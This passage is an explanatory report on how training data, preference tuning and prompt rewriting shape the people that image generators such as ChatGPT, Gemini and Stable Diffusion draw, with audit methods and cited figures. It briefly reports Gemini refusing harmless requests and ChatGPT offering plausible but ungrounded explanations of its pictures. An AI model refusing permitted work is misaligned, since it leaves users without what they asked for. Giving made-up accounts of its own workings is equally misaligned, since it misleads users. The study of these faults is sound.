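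After the first stage, the model had a Japanese encoder, but its image network had still learned only from the original data. If the language of the prompt were enough to change the default, the Japanese face should have appeared then. It appeared only after the image network had trained on pictures with Japanese captions, which suggests that those pictures mattered.

The evidence is only a few sample pictures, not counts. The encoder also continued training in the second stage, which could explain some of the change. A stricter test would give another copy of the model the same amount of extra training on pictures from outside Japan, with captions translated into Japanese. If that copy drew different faces for the same word, the difference would have to come from the pictures.

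*AltDiffusion* extends a similar method to 18 languages. Its developers trained a multilingual text encoder, attached it to an English-only image model and then trained on a large multilingual dataset. They report better results than Stable Diffusion on a benchmark of culture-specific concepts. No comparable before-and-after test of a recent Chinese model, such as Qwen-Image, seems to have been published. Comparing wedding images from a Chinese model with those from an American one would be less informative, since the two models differ in design and tuning as well as in training images.

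### Finding the responsible photographs

To test whether aid photographs caused the white volunteer to appear, a researcher could first search the training data, if the dataset is open. They could collect photographs whose captions contain "volunteer" and "Africa", calculate the share of volunteers who are white, and compare it with the share in the generated pictures. This would show whether the model could have learned the scene from its training data, but not which photographs made a difference. Outsiders can't run this search for Midjourney or Nano Banana Pro, because their training pictures are secret.

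Data attribution goes a step further by estimating how much each training image influenced a particular output. One family of methods uses influence functions, which in their basic form give a training image z and a generated image ẑ the score

I(z, ẑ) = ∇L(ẑ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the training error on an image, and ∇L shows how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter that error. H describes how the total error curves around the trained weights. The score is high when learning from z changes the weights in a direction that also makes ẑ easier to produce. Computing H for billions of weights is impractical, so every method in use approximates it.

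Another method works backwards from the output. It adjusts the trained network so that it "unlearns" the generated picture, and then checks which training images the network has become worse at:

τ(ẑ, z) = L(z, θ₋ẑ) − L(z, θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₋ẑ for the weights after unlearning. A training image with a large τ probably taught the network something it needed for that picture.

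The usual way to check these scores is to remove the top-ranked images, retrain the model from scratch and see whether it can still generate the picture. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) calls this the only reliable way to assess attribution in diffusion models. It works because two models trained on nearly the same data tend to generate similar pictures from the same starting noise, so if the picture changes a lot after a removal, the removed images mattered.

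Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, using a model trained on 100,000 MSCOCO images. For each of 110 generated pictures, they used each method to select 4,000 training images, retrained the model without them, and measured how much its error on that picture rose.

| How the 4,000 images were chosen | Time per generated picture | Rise in error (× 10⁻³) |
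|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 3.47 |
| Similar pixels | 0.6 seconds | 3.98 |
| Similar according to CLIP | 0.01 seconds | 6.44 |
| Similar according to DINO, an image-recognition network | 0.01 seconds | 8.06 |
| Wang and colleagues' fast method | 0.02 seconds | 9.35 |
| D-TRAK, an influence-function method | 47 seconds | 9.59 |
| Unlearning | 2.3 hours | 10.70 |

Removing random images raised the error by 3.47. Removing the images found by the unlearning method raised it by a further 7.23, while removing lookalikes chosen by DINO added 4.59, or 63 per cent as much, and removing those chosen by CLIP added 41 per cent as much. Resemblance is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to influence. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly argues that methods based on similarity often perform poorly because they ignore how the generator behaves. It instead compares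 small patches of the images, using a formula derived from the theory of diffusion models.

These results are hard to extend to a commercial generator. Wang and colleagues also applied their fast method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, but retraining it would have taken too much computing, so they could check only whether the fast method agreed with the slow one. If the slow method is wrong about Stable Diffusion, the fast one will be wrong in the same way. The researchers ranked 100,000 candidates from LAION-400M for each test picture, but version 1.4 learned from parts of the larger LAION-5B, so some candidates may never have been in its training data.

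A stereotype raises a further difficulty, because it is a tendency across many outputs and attribution usually explains one picture at a time. The effect of a set of photographs B on the tendency is

Δ_B = P(white volunteer | prompt, all data) − P(white volunteer | prompt, data without B)

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 training pictures of volunteers with African children show a white volunteer, and one charity supplied 500 of those 9,000. If the developer removed that charity's pictures, a model that reproduces the proportions in its data would show white volunteers 89.5 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent. To get down to 50 per cent, the developer would have to remove 8,000 of the 9,000. Each source's photographs make almost no difference on their own, although together they produce the stereotype.

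A convincing experiment would therefore remove a whole genre from the training data, such as all pictures of foreign volunteers with African children, and retrain the model. A second version would be trained with the same number of randomly chosen pictures removed instead. Each version would need several training runs, since two runs on identical data can differ. If white volunteers became much rarer only in the first version's images, the genre would be responsible. Friedrich and colleagues' experiment with unsafe images shows that researchers can retrain a text-to-image model on several versions of a dataset, though not yet at the size of Nano Banana Pro.

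Developers could also design models so that removal is easy. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, point out that attribution has no guaranteed accuracy for any given output. They train a small add-on separately for each source of data and combine these with a fixed base model:

θ_S = θ₀ + Σ w_g · Δθ_g

θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, Δθ_g for the changes learned from source g alone, and w_g for how relevant that source is to the prompt. Dropping a source's add-on and recalculating the relevance weights gives exactly the model that would have resulted from building it without that source. In their tests, removing a source mainly changed the pictures that had relied on it.

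The method applies only to models built this way from the start, and it does not change the base model. If a charity's photographs were among the web pictures used to train it, removing the charity's add-on would not remove the photographs' influence.

### Logos as evidence

A generator is unlikely to put a real charity's logo on a T-shirt by chance, so the logo is a more specific clue to the training data than a straw hut or a dusty road. It doesn't identify the source, though, which could be news photographs, a web page about the charity, a shop that sells the T-shirt or another generator's picture. Google also describes Gemini 3 Pro Image as a large language model, so it may have learned from text that aid volunteers wear such shirts.

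The strength of the clue depends on how much more likely the logo is to appear if the charity's own photographs were in the training data. Suppose the logo has a 60 per cent chance of appearing in a batch of pictures if the training data included those photographs, and a 50 per cent chance if it included only the other sources. Seeing the logo then multiplies the odds that Google used the charity's photographs by only 60/50 = 1.2.

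Proof that Google trained the model on the charity's photographs would not explain why the volunteer is a white woman. The model could have learned the logo from one set of pictures and the white woman from another. Retraining without the charity's photographs might remove the logo but not the woman, because the model could still learn to depict volunteers as white women from many other pictures.

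## The default person in ChatGPT's and Gemini's pictures

Retraining an image model without some of its photographs would show how those photographs affect its output, but the pictures people get from ChatGPT or Gemini also depend on other things. A chatbot processes the request first, often under hidden instructions, and may reword it. The developer has usually also tuned the image model after training it on web pictures. In 2025, two informal collections of ChatGPT's pictures showed such different default people that the training images alone probably can't explain both.

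### The man in the self-portraits

Shortly after OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, the AI researcher Daniel Paleka asked ChatGPT to draw itself as a human. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Sees Itself as a Smiling Brown-Haired White Man* quotes Paleka's Substack post and reports that the result was consistently a bearded, brown-haired white man with glasses. The man stayed the same when Paleka asked for a manga version, a comic-book version and a tarot card.

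Paleka offered three explanations. OpenAI might have deliberately chosen a default person to keep the model from accidentally drawing real people. Its staff might, as a joke, have made the self-portrait resemble a particular person. Or the man might be "an emergent property of the training data".

There is little evidence for the first two. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says that the company allowed pictures of adult public figures at launch, which weakens the case that it used a stock face to avoid drawing real people. The default also varies. BlueSky Thinking's *The ChatGPT Selfies That Capture The Myth Of Neutral Technology* describes a request for a selfie of ChatGPT that produced a dark-haired young woman in her bedroom. The word "selfie" or a different version of the model could explain the change, but if OpenAI had settled on one character, it would probably have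 stayed the same in either case.

The third explanation needs more detail, because the web has few photographs of ChatGPT as a human. The model would have to produce the man from indirect associations, perhaps from text and pictures that link AI with young male programmers. Such associations could make him a likely choice, but they don't explain why he appears almost every time.

The same problem arises when the prompt has nothing to do with AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* describes a 2026 study by Gauri Sood, Banaji and others at Harvard. They asked GPT-Image-1, the version of the 4o generator that OpenAI sells to developers, for a realistic image of a human 100 times. It nearly always drew a white man in his thirties with dark hair and dark eyes. Replacing "human" with "person" or "somebody" made no difference.

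Banaji argues that the word "human" must be associated with people of every kind, and concludes that the training data are not the problem here. That goes too far, since nobody outside OpenAI has seen the captions. But even if 80 per cent of the training pictures captioned "a human" showed such men, far more than any audited web collection would suggest, a model that sampled in proportion would still draw somebody else about 20 times in 100. Something after the initial training, or in the sampling, must have narrowed the range of people shown. The data may still have determined which kind of person became the default, much as the training mix determined which group truncation removed from StyleGAN's output.

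OpenAI's own figures show the same narrowing for sex. OpenAI had 4o generate 20 pictures for each prompt, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". Women appeared in 21 per cent of the pictures of individuals. If every prompt had produced a woman 21 per cent of the time, fewer than one prompt in a hundred would have produced 20 people of the same sex, but 54 per cent did. Most prompts therefore produce almost all men or almost all women, and the 21 per cent figure mainly reflects which prompts OpenAI chose. Race varied more, with 85 per cent of prompts producing at least two racial groups.

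The default person also varies by subject and is not always a white man. In a small test in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, GPT-Image-1 drew men in 80 per cent of its 20 pictures of programmers but only 35 per cent of its 20 pictures of nurses.

### Pictures of 1,125 people at work

Around the same time, Kieran Snyder, who writes a newsletter about data, asked ChatGPT to use everything it knew about her to make a picture of her at work. The picture got many details right but showed Snyder, who is white, as a Black woman. After she posted about it on LinkedIn, more than 1,500 people sent her their own pictures. *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work* excludes pictures that were made with other tools or came without ChatGPT's explanation of its assumptions.

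Black women, nearly all in their thirties, appeared in 43 per cent of the remaining pictures, although only about 5 per cent of the people who sent pictures were Black women of that age. Most of these pictures showed what looked like the same smiling woman with a laptop. She appeared in 39 per cent of the whole collection. About 20 per cent of the senders were Asian, but only about 15 of the 1,125 pictures showed anyone East or South Asian.

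The sample was self-selected. Snyder's post showed a white woman whom ChatGPT had drawn as Black, and readers with a similar surprise had more reason to reply than readers whose picture looked like them. If they were five times as likely to send in their pictures, the true share of Black women would be about 13 per cent instead of 43. That is still well above 5 per cent, so only stronger selection could explain the whole excess, but the size of the excess is unknown.

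Snyder's prompt also differs from "a person" because the request included information ChatGPT had about each user, which could come from earlier conversations about work, hobbies or hair. In LawNext's *What ChatGPT Has Learned About Me* (2025), for example, ChatGPT was asked to draw a legal journalist. It first wrote a description of someone in their fifties or sixties with glasses and salt-and-pepper hair, which, according to its reply, was based on the user's "vibe". A description like that sets the person's age and appearance before the image model receives it.

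ChatGPT told Snyder that it had inferred a darker skin tone from earlier cues. It told other users that a white or male figure was "a neutral guess based on common defaults". These explanations are weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a picture without any record of how it was made. ChatGPT also did not use photographs that some users had already uploaded, so its pictures were not literally based on "everything it knows".

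Snyder thinks OpenAI was trying to cover up a bias in the data, so that ChatGPT drew a Black woman whenever it didn't treat a case as neutral, such as a job in human resources. That is possible, but her pictures can't show whether the cause was a hidden instruction or an association that the language model had learned from text. The repetition of one woman does suggest that the chatbot and the image model each played a part. The chatbot may have chosen a Black woman in her thirties for many users, and the image model may then have drawn nearly the same woman each time it received that description. A direct test would be to give the image model the description without the chatbot and see whether the same woman appears.

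### What preference tuning rewards

After the main training, developers usually tune a generator to score well with a reward model. A common version of this tuning also penalises the generator for moving far from its starting point. Its ideal result is

p_tuned(x | y) ∝ p_base(x | y) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here p_base is the model before tuning, r is the reward for picture x given prompt y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A lower β lets the reward change the model more.

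Suppose the base model draws men 60 per cent of the time for some prompt, and pictures of men score 2β higher than pictures of women. The odds of a man rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11, so the tuned model draws men 92 per cent of the time. The formula may also explain the man who kept reappearing. If one kind of face makes up only 5 per cent of the base model's pictures but scores 5β above the others, it makes up 89 per cent after tuning. OpenAI has not said how it tuned 4o, so these examples show only that tuning could have such an effect.

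Reward models score people differently. As described earlier, the noise adjustments that Abdel Magid and colleagues tested turned most non-White people White. Adjusting the noise to raise the ImageReward score also made more than 39 per cent of the women look like men. With PickScore, another reward model, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Men's faces also tended to score higher in mostly male occupations, and women's faces in mostly female ones. In a number of mostly female occupations, men's faces scored higher, but women's faces did not score higher in any mostly male occupation.

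Isolating the effect of tuning on a generator's weights requires comparing the same model before and after tuning. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this for two pairs of text-to-video models in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. They had each model make ten videos for each of 42 prompts, such as "a person is baking", with a short description of the scene. Three vision-language models labelled the main person in each video by majority vote.

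| Perceived ethnicity | ModelScope (base) | InstructVideo (tuned) | VideoCrafter-2 (base) | T2V-Turbo (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 407 | 413 | 374 | 373 |
| East Asian | 8 | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| Middle Eastern | 1 | 2 | 19 | 43 |
| Black | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Latino | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These counts, out of 420 videos per model, come from converting the paper's scores, which give each group's distance from an equal share. The scores add up only if an equal share means one fifth for the first three models and one quarter for T2V-Turbo, which drew one group fewer. Compared on the same basis, the number of White people hardly changed with T2V-Turbo, although Cai and colleagues say that the model reduced the dominance of White people. East Asian people nearly disappeared, and the number of Middle Eastern people more than doubled.

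To measure sex, Cai and colleagues used prompts that named an ethnicity, such as "an East Asian person". Tuning raised the average share of men from 74.1 to 76.5 per cent in the first pair of models and from 87.9 to 91.5 per cent in the second. Nearly all of the skew toward men was already present in the base models.

The developers of InstructVideo and T2V-Turbo used versions of HPS, the reward model that most strongly favoured White faces in Abdel Magid and colleagues' test. From that result, one would expect far more White people in T2V-Turbo's videos, but there were none. We therefore can't reliably predict what a tuned generator will draw from a reward model's preferences, at least without knowing how strongly the developer tuned the generator towards them. T2V-Turbo's developers also used two other scoring models, which could have counteracted HPS's preference.

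The human judges' preferences are less clear than the effect of tuning. In HPDv2, a public collection of judgements, people preferred pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities, but in Pick-a-Pic, another collection, they preferred pictures of women for 11 of 18. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as HPDv2's would occur about one time in 13, and one at least as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's about one time in two.

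Cai and colleagues found better evidence that the reward matters in a further experiment, where they tuned one video model with several reward models. The videos shifted towards men or women, whichever the reward model favoured. The training videos were the same in each case, so the difference came from the tuning.

### How ChatGPT rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3

Rewriting changes the people in the pictures without touching the image model. When OpenAI connected DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, it had GPT-4 turn vague requests into detailed prompts. Let u be the user's words, h the hidden instructions, m whatever the chatbot knows about the user, and r the rewritten prompt. The pictures the user sees then follow

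p(x | u, h, m) = Σ_r P(r | u, h, m) · p(x | r)

The last factor is the image model, the only one that an audit of captioned training pictures addresses directly. Suppose an image model draws women in 12.5 per cent of its pictures of "an engineer". If the chatbot adds "female" to 30 per cent of such requests, adds "male" to another 30 per cent and leaves the rest unchanged, the user will see women in 35 per cent of the pictures.

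In an early trial with users, DALL·E 3 tended to depict young white women. To counter this, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions so that its rewritten prompts described a wider range of people. After the change, a request for a portrait of a veterinarian produced a more varied set of people.

OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how well they produced the descriptions it wanted, though the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the new ones 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step by another language model raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, one of the weaker corrections it had tried, partly because a second step would have made users wait longer.

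Rewriting also added things nobody had asked for. The rewrite of one early prompt about a kingdom of tiny potato kings included a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potato citizens. In another example, adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed the background as well as the man. A rewriter that names an ethnicity to vary the people can therefore also introduce a stereotyped setting.

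In OpenAI's 2025 figures for DALL·E 3, 86 per cent of the individuals were men, 90 per cent were White and none were Black. The pictures in the earlier trial were mostly of women, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The trial used requests from real users, while the later test used short prompts about jobs and moods, and OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT's instructions in between. Relying on only one set of figures would lead to the wrong conclusion about which sex DALL·E 3 favours.

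### Gemini's historical pictures

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people in February 2024, using the company's Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and apparent refusals to show white people. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people on 22 February.

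The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

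Raghavan doesn't say whether "tuning" meant changing the model's weights, rewriting prompts or both. Rewriting prompts would easily produce this kind of error. A rule that adds an ethnicity whenever the user names none treats "a German soldier in 1943" like "a person walking a dog", even though the first prompt implies a good deal about the person's ethnicity.

The incident is the clearest case of a product's output differing from its training pictures. Photographs of the German army in the Second World War overwhelmingly show white men, and a model that only reproduced them would have drawn white men. Someone who inferred Google's training data from Gemini's pictures would have wrongly concluded that it included many photographs of German soldiers who weren't white men.

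OpenAI later tested its own products for the same fault, with prompts such as "the founding fathers". The people matched expectations in 92 per cent of DALL·E 3's pictures and 97 per cent of 4o's. A model can therefore vary the doctors it draws and still get most historical groups right, though 4o's doctors and other individuals were mostly men.

### Separating the stages

If any stage can change the mix of people, comparing that mix with the training data isn't enough to tell where it came from, whether or not the two match. Two errors can even cancel out, as in this invented example.

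| Stage | Women among the engineers |
|---|---|
| Training pictures captioned only "engineer" | 12.5% |
| Base model | 12.5% |
| After preference tuning | 5% |
| Finished product, which adds "female" to 8% of requests | 12.6% |

Tuning removed more than half of the women and rewriting put them back, so an auditor who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that the product faithfully reproduces its data. The women might also look different after rewriting, since they now come from pictures captioned "female engineer".

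To isolate the effect of tuning, an auditor needs both the base model and the tuned one, and should run them with the same prompts and sampler settings. Cai and colleagues could do this because the developers of the video models they studied had released them. Commercial developers rarely release a base model, so outsiders can't run this comparison on ChatGPT or Gemini.

To isolate what the app adds, the auditor can send the same prompts to the app and to the API, the direct connection that companies sell to programmers. A language-model study by Steven Lehr, Mary Cipperman and Banaji, which the Association for Psychological Science also describes, shows how to find the cause of a difference. In the web versions, chatbots paired positive words with their own names and negative words with a competitor's, but the effect vanished through the API. The researchers then found a line in the web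 version that stated which model it was. When they added that line to the API version, the effect came back, which identified the line as the cause. For pictures, the auditor could copy the chatbot's rewritten prompt into the API and see whether the app's mix of people returns.

The API sometimes makes such additions too. OpenAI said in 2023 that ChatGPT and the DALL·E 3 API had different safeguards in some cases, which implies that the API had some of its own. Both may therefore rewrite prompts even if an auditor finds no difference between them.

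In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 pictures through APIs, using "a person, photorealistic" and three similar prompts. More than 96 per cent of the people from both GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image were white. In OpenAI's test of 4o, the figure for individuals was 67 per cent. The difference is weak evidence that ChatGPT's hidden instructions have an effect, because OpenAI tested an older model, used prompts about jobs and moods, and labelled race differently.

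Balestrio also found that Gemini's model mostly drew women and OpenAI's mostly drew men. The two companies probably trained on many of the same web pages, so the difference may come from later stages. But each company also has its own private data, captions and filters, which could explain it too.

Researchers also need to control for users' histories. A researcher repeating Snyder's request could use new accounts with no saved information, then add one detail at a time, such as a job in human resources. If the Black woman with the laptop appeared only after that detail was added, the chatbot's inference from the job would explain the picture. The researcher should generate all the pictures within the same few days, since a company can change hidden instructions overnight.

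The text stage now does more before an image is drawn. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt. Unlike the 2025 addendum, neither that card nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives figures for the sex or race of the people drawn.

### Should a product vary people deliberately?

Supporters of deliberate variety point out that some default is unavoidable. Without intervention, the default depends on which pictures people put online, how they captioned them and what a few thousand raters liked, and none of that was a considered decision about what an engineer should look like. Raghavan adds that Google's users live all over the world and the product should work for all of them.

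Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that Elon Musk and other critics of Gemini called Google "woke", and Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* says that the pictures often downplayed or ignored white people. Part of this complaint is about accuracy, and Google agreed with that part. Another part is about consent, because a user who types one prompt and receives the result of another loses some control, usually without knowing it. OpenAI concedes that rewriting a prompt may change its meaning, carry biases of its own and go against what the user wants.

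People who want more variety raise a different objection. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* compares plain prompts with the same prompts plus an instruction to avoid bias, and argues that the instruction only hides the stereotypes. The test has only 22 pictures, but OpenAI gave a better example. When users asked for two people holding signs that said "we the people", the wording could bypass DALL·E 3's instructions on diversity, and the pictures fell back on the model's defaults. Correcting the model's tuning would address such cases. Cai and colleagues report that reward models trained on rebalanced preferences can steer a generator, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to add more diverse examples to 4o's later training.

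The accuracy objection is strong when the rule applies to every prompt, but exempting historical and specific requests would answer most of it. The consent objection is harder to answer by improving the rule, though showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them turn rewriting off would mostly meet it. Neither change settles how varied the people should be. OpenAI says there is no single correct balance and that its choices may not match the population of any particular region. It eventually aims to adapt open-ended pictures to the user's location, so the same image model would by default draw an engineer differently for a user in Tokyo than for one in Lagos.

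## Auditing a model whose training images are secret

A company that wants to adapt its pictures to a user's location, as OpenAI does, has to choose a population to match. Outside auditors also have to choose a population for comparison when a model's training images are secret. Seshadri and colleagues could look up the images of engineers that Stable Diffusion had learned from because LAION was public. The training images of Midjourney, ChatGPT and Gemini are not public, and even a model that anyone can download may come without its training data. Auditors therefore compare the output with data they can look up, such as census figures, workforce statistics or image search results.

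### Occupations, places and surnames

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares images from three models with US census data. Most earlier audits prompted models with occupations. This one adds places and surnames, because the census also records the racial make-up of places such as Baltimore and of people with surnames such as Charles. Occupations, places and surnames don't mention race but are associated with it, so they can serve as proxies.

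The idea comes from American discrimination law. Employers and lenders rarely admit to a racial motive, so courts and agencies look at how they treat people with certain names or from certain neighbourhoods. Mucher and colleagues want an audit that a public body, such as a school district choosing software, could use without telling the company whom its model should depict. They avoid such instructions because a legal duty to meet racial targets might be unconstitutional, and they say only that their kind of audit is arguably permissible.

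The researchers chose 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, taking those that rank highest for each racial group. A typical prompt was "A person from Baltimore", followed by instructions for a plain ID-style portrait. They generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models (Flux Schnell, Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo), about 45,000 in all. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each person as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other.

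To compare the labels with the census, they used the total variation distance:

D = ½ · Σ |P(r) − Q(r)|

Here P(r) is the share of group r among the generated people and Q(r) is its share in the census. Suppose a city is 50 per cent Black, 40 per cent White and 10 per cent Hispanic, but the people a model generates are 20, 70 and 10 per cent. The differences are 30, 30 and 0 points, and half their sum is 30 points, or 0.30. To match the city, 30 of every 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group.

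| Prompts that name | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An occupation | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| A place | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| A surname | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

Flux and Imagen have almost the same average distance, but that measure doesn't show which groups are missing. All three models generated too few Black people, and Imagen generated the fewest, 172 in about 15,000 pictures. Whenever the census share of Black people was above 5 per cent, Imagen's share was lower. The models did best with surnames that point to one national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, and worse with names like Charles, which many Black Americans have.

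Stable Diffusion is furthest from the census partly because it drew many Asian people, for example as chief executives and actors. Mucher and colleagues point out that this is closer to the world's population than to the American one. Stable Diffusion also drew the widest range of skin tones. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, the people labelled Black averaged 31.5 in its pictures, 48.0 in Flux's and 50.1 in Imagen's. (Lighting and shadows affect these figures, since a program read them from the pixels.)

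In all three models' images, the people labelled Black looked more alike than the people in any other group. Stable Diffusion drew nearly the same face for "A person from Oakland" and "A person from Queens". Comparing each group's share of the images with its share of the population can't detect this, because a model could match the Black share of Baltimore's population by drawing the same Black man repeatedly.

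### How far to trust the distances

Two members of the team labelled 300 of the pictures to check Gemini's labels. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.786 with each other and 0.715 on average with Gemini. For the Hispanic group, agreement was only 0.463, partly because Gemini often used that label for people whom the two raters saw as White. If Gemini did this for one White-looking person in ten, it would count a set of 60 White and 10 Hispanic people as 54 White and 16 Hispanic.

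A better classifier would solve only part of the problem, because the census counts people as Hispanic if they describe themselves that way, whatever they look like. Suppose 40 per cent of a city's people are Hispanic and a viewer would take half of them for White. If a model copied the city exactly, only 20 per cent of the people it drew would appear Hispanic, and its distance would be 0.20 instead of 0.

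Chance also adds to the distance, because 100 pictures rarely match a population exactly and the formula counts deviations in both directions. If a population is 60 per cent White, 19 per cent Hispanic, 12 per cent Black, 6 per cent Asian and 3 per cent other, a model drawing from exactly those proportions would still score about 0.06 on average. That is small compared with 0.31, but it could be most of the score for a single prompt with a low score.

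The choice of prompts matters more. The published 95 per cent intervals for the overall averages are only about 0.01 wide, which seems to cover random variation between images but not between prompts. Scores for single prompts have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so if the 150 prompts were a random sample of all possible ones, each average would have a margin of error of nearly 0.03 either way. Stable Diffusion would still be clearly further from the census than Flux and Imagen, but those two could not be ranked. However, the researchers did not choose prompts at random. They favoured places and names that are common in particular groups, and Imagen's largest errors came from names common among Black people and places with large Black populations, so a more ordinary set of prompts might give lower distances.

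The study also covers only fast, cheap models, because its main aim was to test the method. The companies' better models may draw a different mix of people.

### Workforces, clusters and search results

Most earlier audits used a workforce as the reference population. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 Stable Diffusion faces for each of ten occupations with US labour statistics for 2021. A program labelled 99 per cent of the generated software developers White, while the figure for real ones was 56 per cent. It labelled every generated nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant a woman.

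In the US workforce, cooks are more often White than chefs are, but Stable Diffusion drew mostly non-White cooks and mostly White chefs. A model that only exaggerated the workforce's proportions would not reverse this difference. Bianchi and colleagues link the reversal to prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks. They studied only ten occupations, so this explanation is tentative.

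They said they chose US figures because the training data came from the US, the models reproduce American norms, and the US records the sex and race of the people in each occupation. The last reason is the strongest. The claim about the training data is weaker because LAION gathered its pictures from web pages around the world, and Girrbach and colleagues later found that its captions mention India about as often as the United States.

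In 2023 the Bloomberg reporters Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass also compared workers in generated images with real workers. According to Mucher and colleagues, the reporters generated 300 images for each of 14 prompts and had people judge skin tone by eye.

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues avoided labelling anyone's race or gender, reasoning that a generated person has neither. They made 2,040 pictures from 68 prompts that named an identity, such as a Black woman at work. A program converted each picture to a list of numbers and grouped similar pictures into 24 clusters. The researchers then generated pictures for 146 professions and recorded which cluster each picture fell into. About 40 per cent fell into a single cluster, made up largely of pictures from prompts for White men.

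The table groups the professions into fifths by women's share of each profession's US workforce. It shows the percentage of pictures in each fifth that fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

| Professions | US workforce, women | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
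| Fifth with the most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce's share of women in the professions with the fewest and the most women, but it produced too few women in the mixed professions. An average over all jobs would partly hide this shortfall. For DALL·E 2, the clusters associated with the word "Black" made up between 3.4 and 5.3 per cent of the pictures in each fifth of the professions, although Black people's share of the workforce rose from 4.7 to 22.1 per cent across those fifths. This pattern looks more like a general scarcity of Black people in the pictures than a link between race and particular jobs.

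Using clusters avoids having to decide who counts as a woman, but it makes the comparison with labour statistics less exact. Some "woman" clusters also contain many images from prompts for non-binary people, and some images of women fall into other clusters. The measured differences between models are therefore more reliable than the measured gap between any one model and the workforce.

DALL·E 2 also shows how hard it is to audit a closed product. Bianchi and colleagues saw a range of skin tones in its pictures of occupations and credited OpenAI's safeguards for it, whereas Luccioni and colleagues found it the least diverse of the three systems they tested. Luccioni's group used the model through an API and couldn't check whether OpenAI was rewriting the prompts or whether the model changed from one day to the next. The two groups may have tested different versions.

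Image search results can serve as a reference for prompts that official statistics don't cover, such as "a beautiful town". *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compared 16,000 generated pictures on 160 topics with 8,000 results from Google Image Search. When the prompt described a place favourably, 99 per cent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures showed Western settings, compared with about 62 per cent of Google's. About 30 per cent of Google's showed Asian settings and 8 per cent Middle Eastern ones. That leaves almost none for Africa, so a generator could match Google's results without ever showing a beautiful African town.

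Porikli and Porikli give the search results only a paragraph, without a table, and some of their other figures differ between text and tables, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Results also vary by search engine, so an auditor who uses image search has to choose an engine as well as a query. *Representativeness and face-ism* (2022) compared Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex and found that women were especially underrepresented in results for "person" on Bing and Yandex.

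### A stereotype as an excess over the truth

Many audits treat any departure from an equal split as bias. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, object that this makes no sense for many traits. By that standard, an unbiased model would put turbans on half of all Iranians, although by their figures only 0.2 per cent wear one. They also think a stereotype has a direction. A model that draws mostly female doctors is biased, but it is not repeating the familiar stereotype that doctors are men. Their score for a trait A in a group C is therefore

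Ψ = max(0, P(A | generated pictures of C) − P*(A | C))

where P* is the true share of people in the group who have the trait. The score is zero whenever the model draws the trait less often than it occurs in reality.

They made 2,000 pictures per nationality with each model and used CLIP to detect the traits. Turbans appeared on 27.3 per cent of the Iranians in Stable Diffusion 2's pictures, 69 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3's and 38.2 per cent in FLUX.1's. These rates are far above the true figure, whatever it is exactly, and neither comparing the pictures with workforce data nor counting men and women would have revealed the excess.

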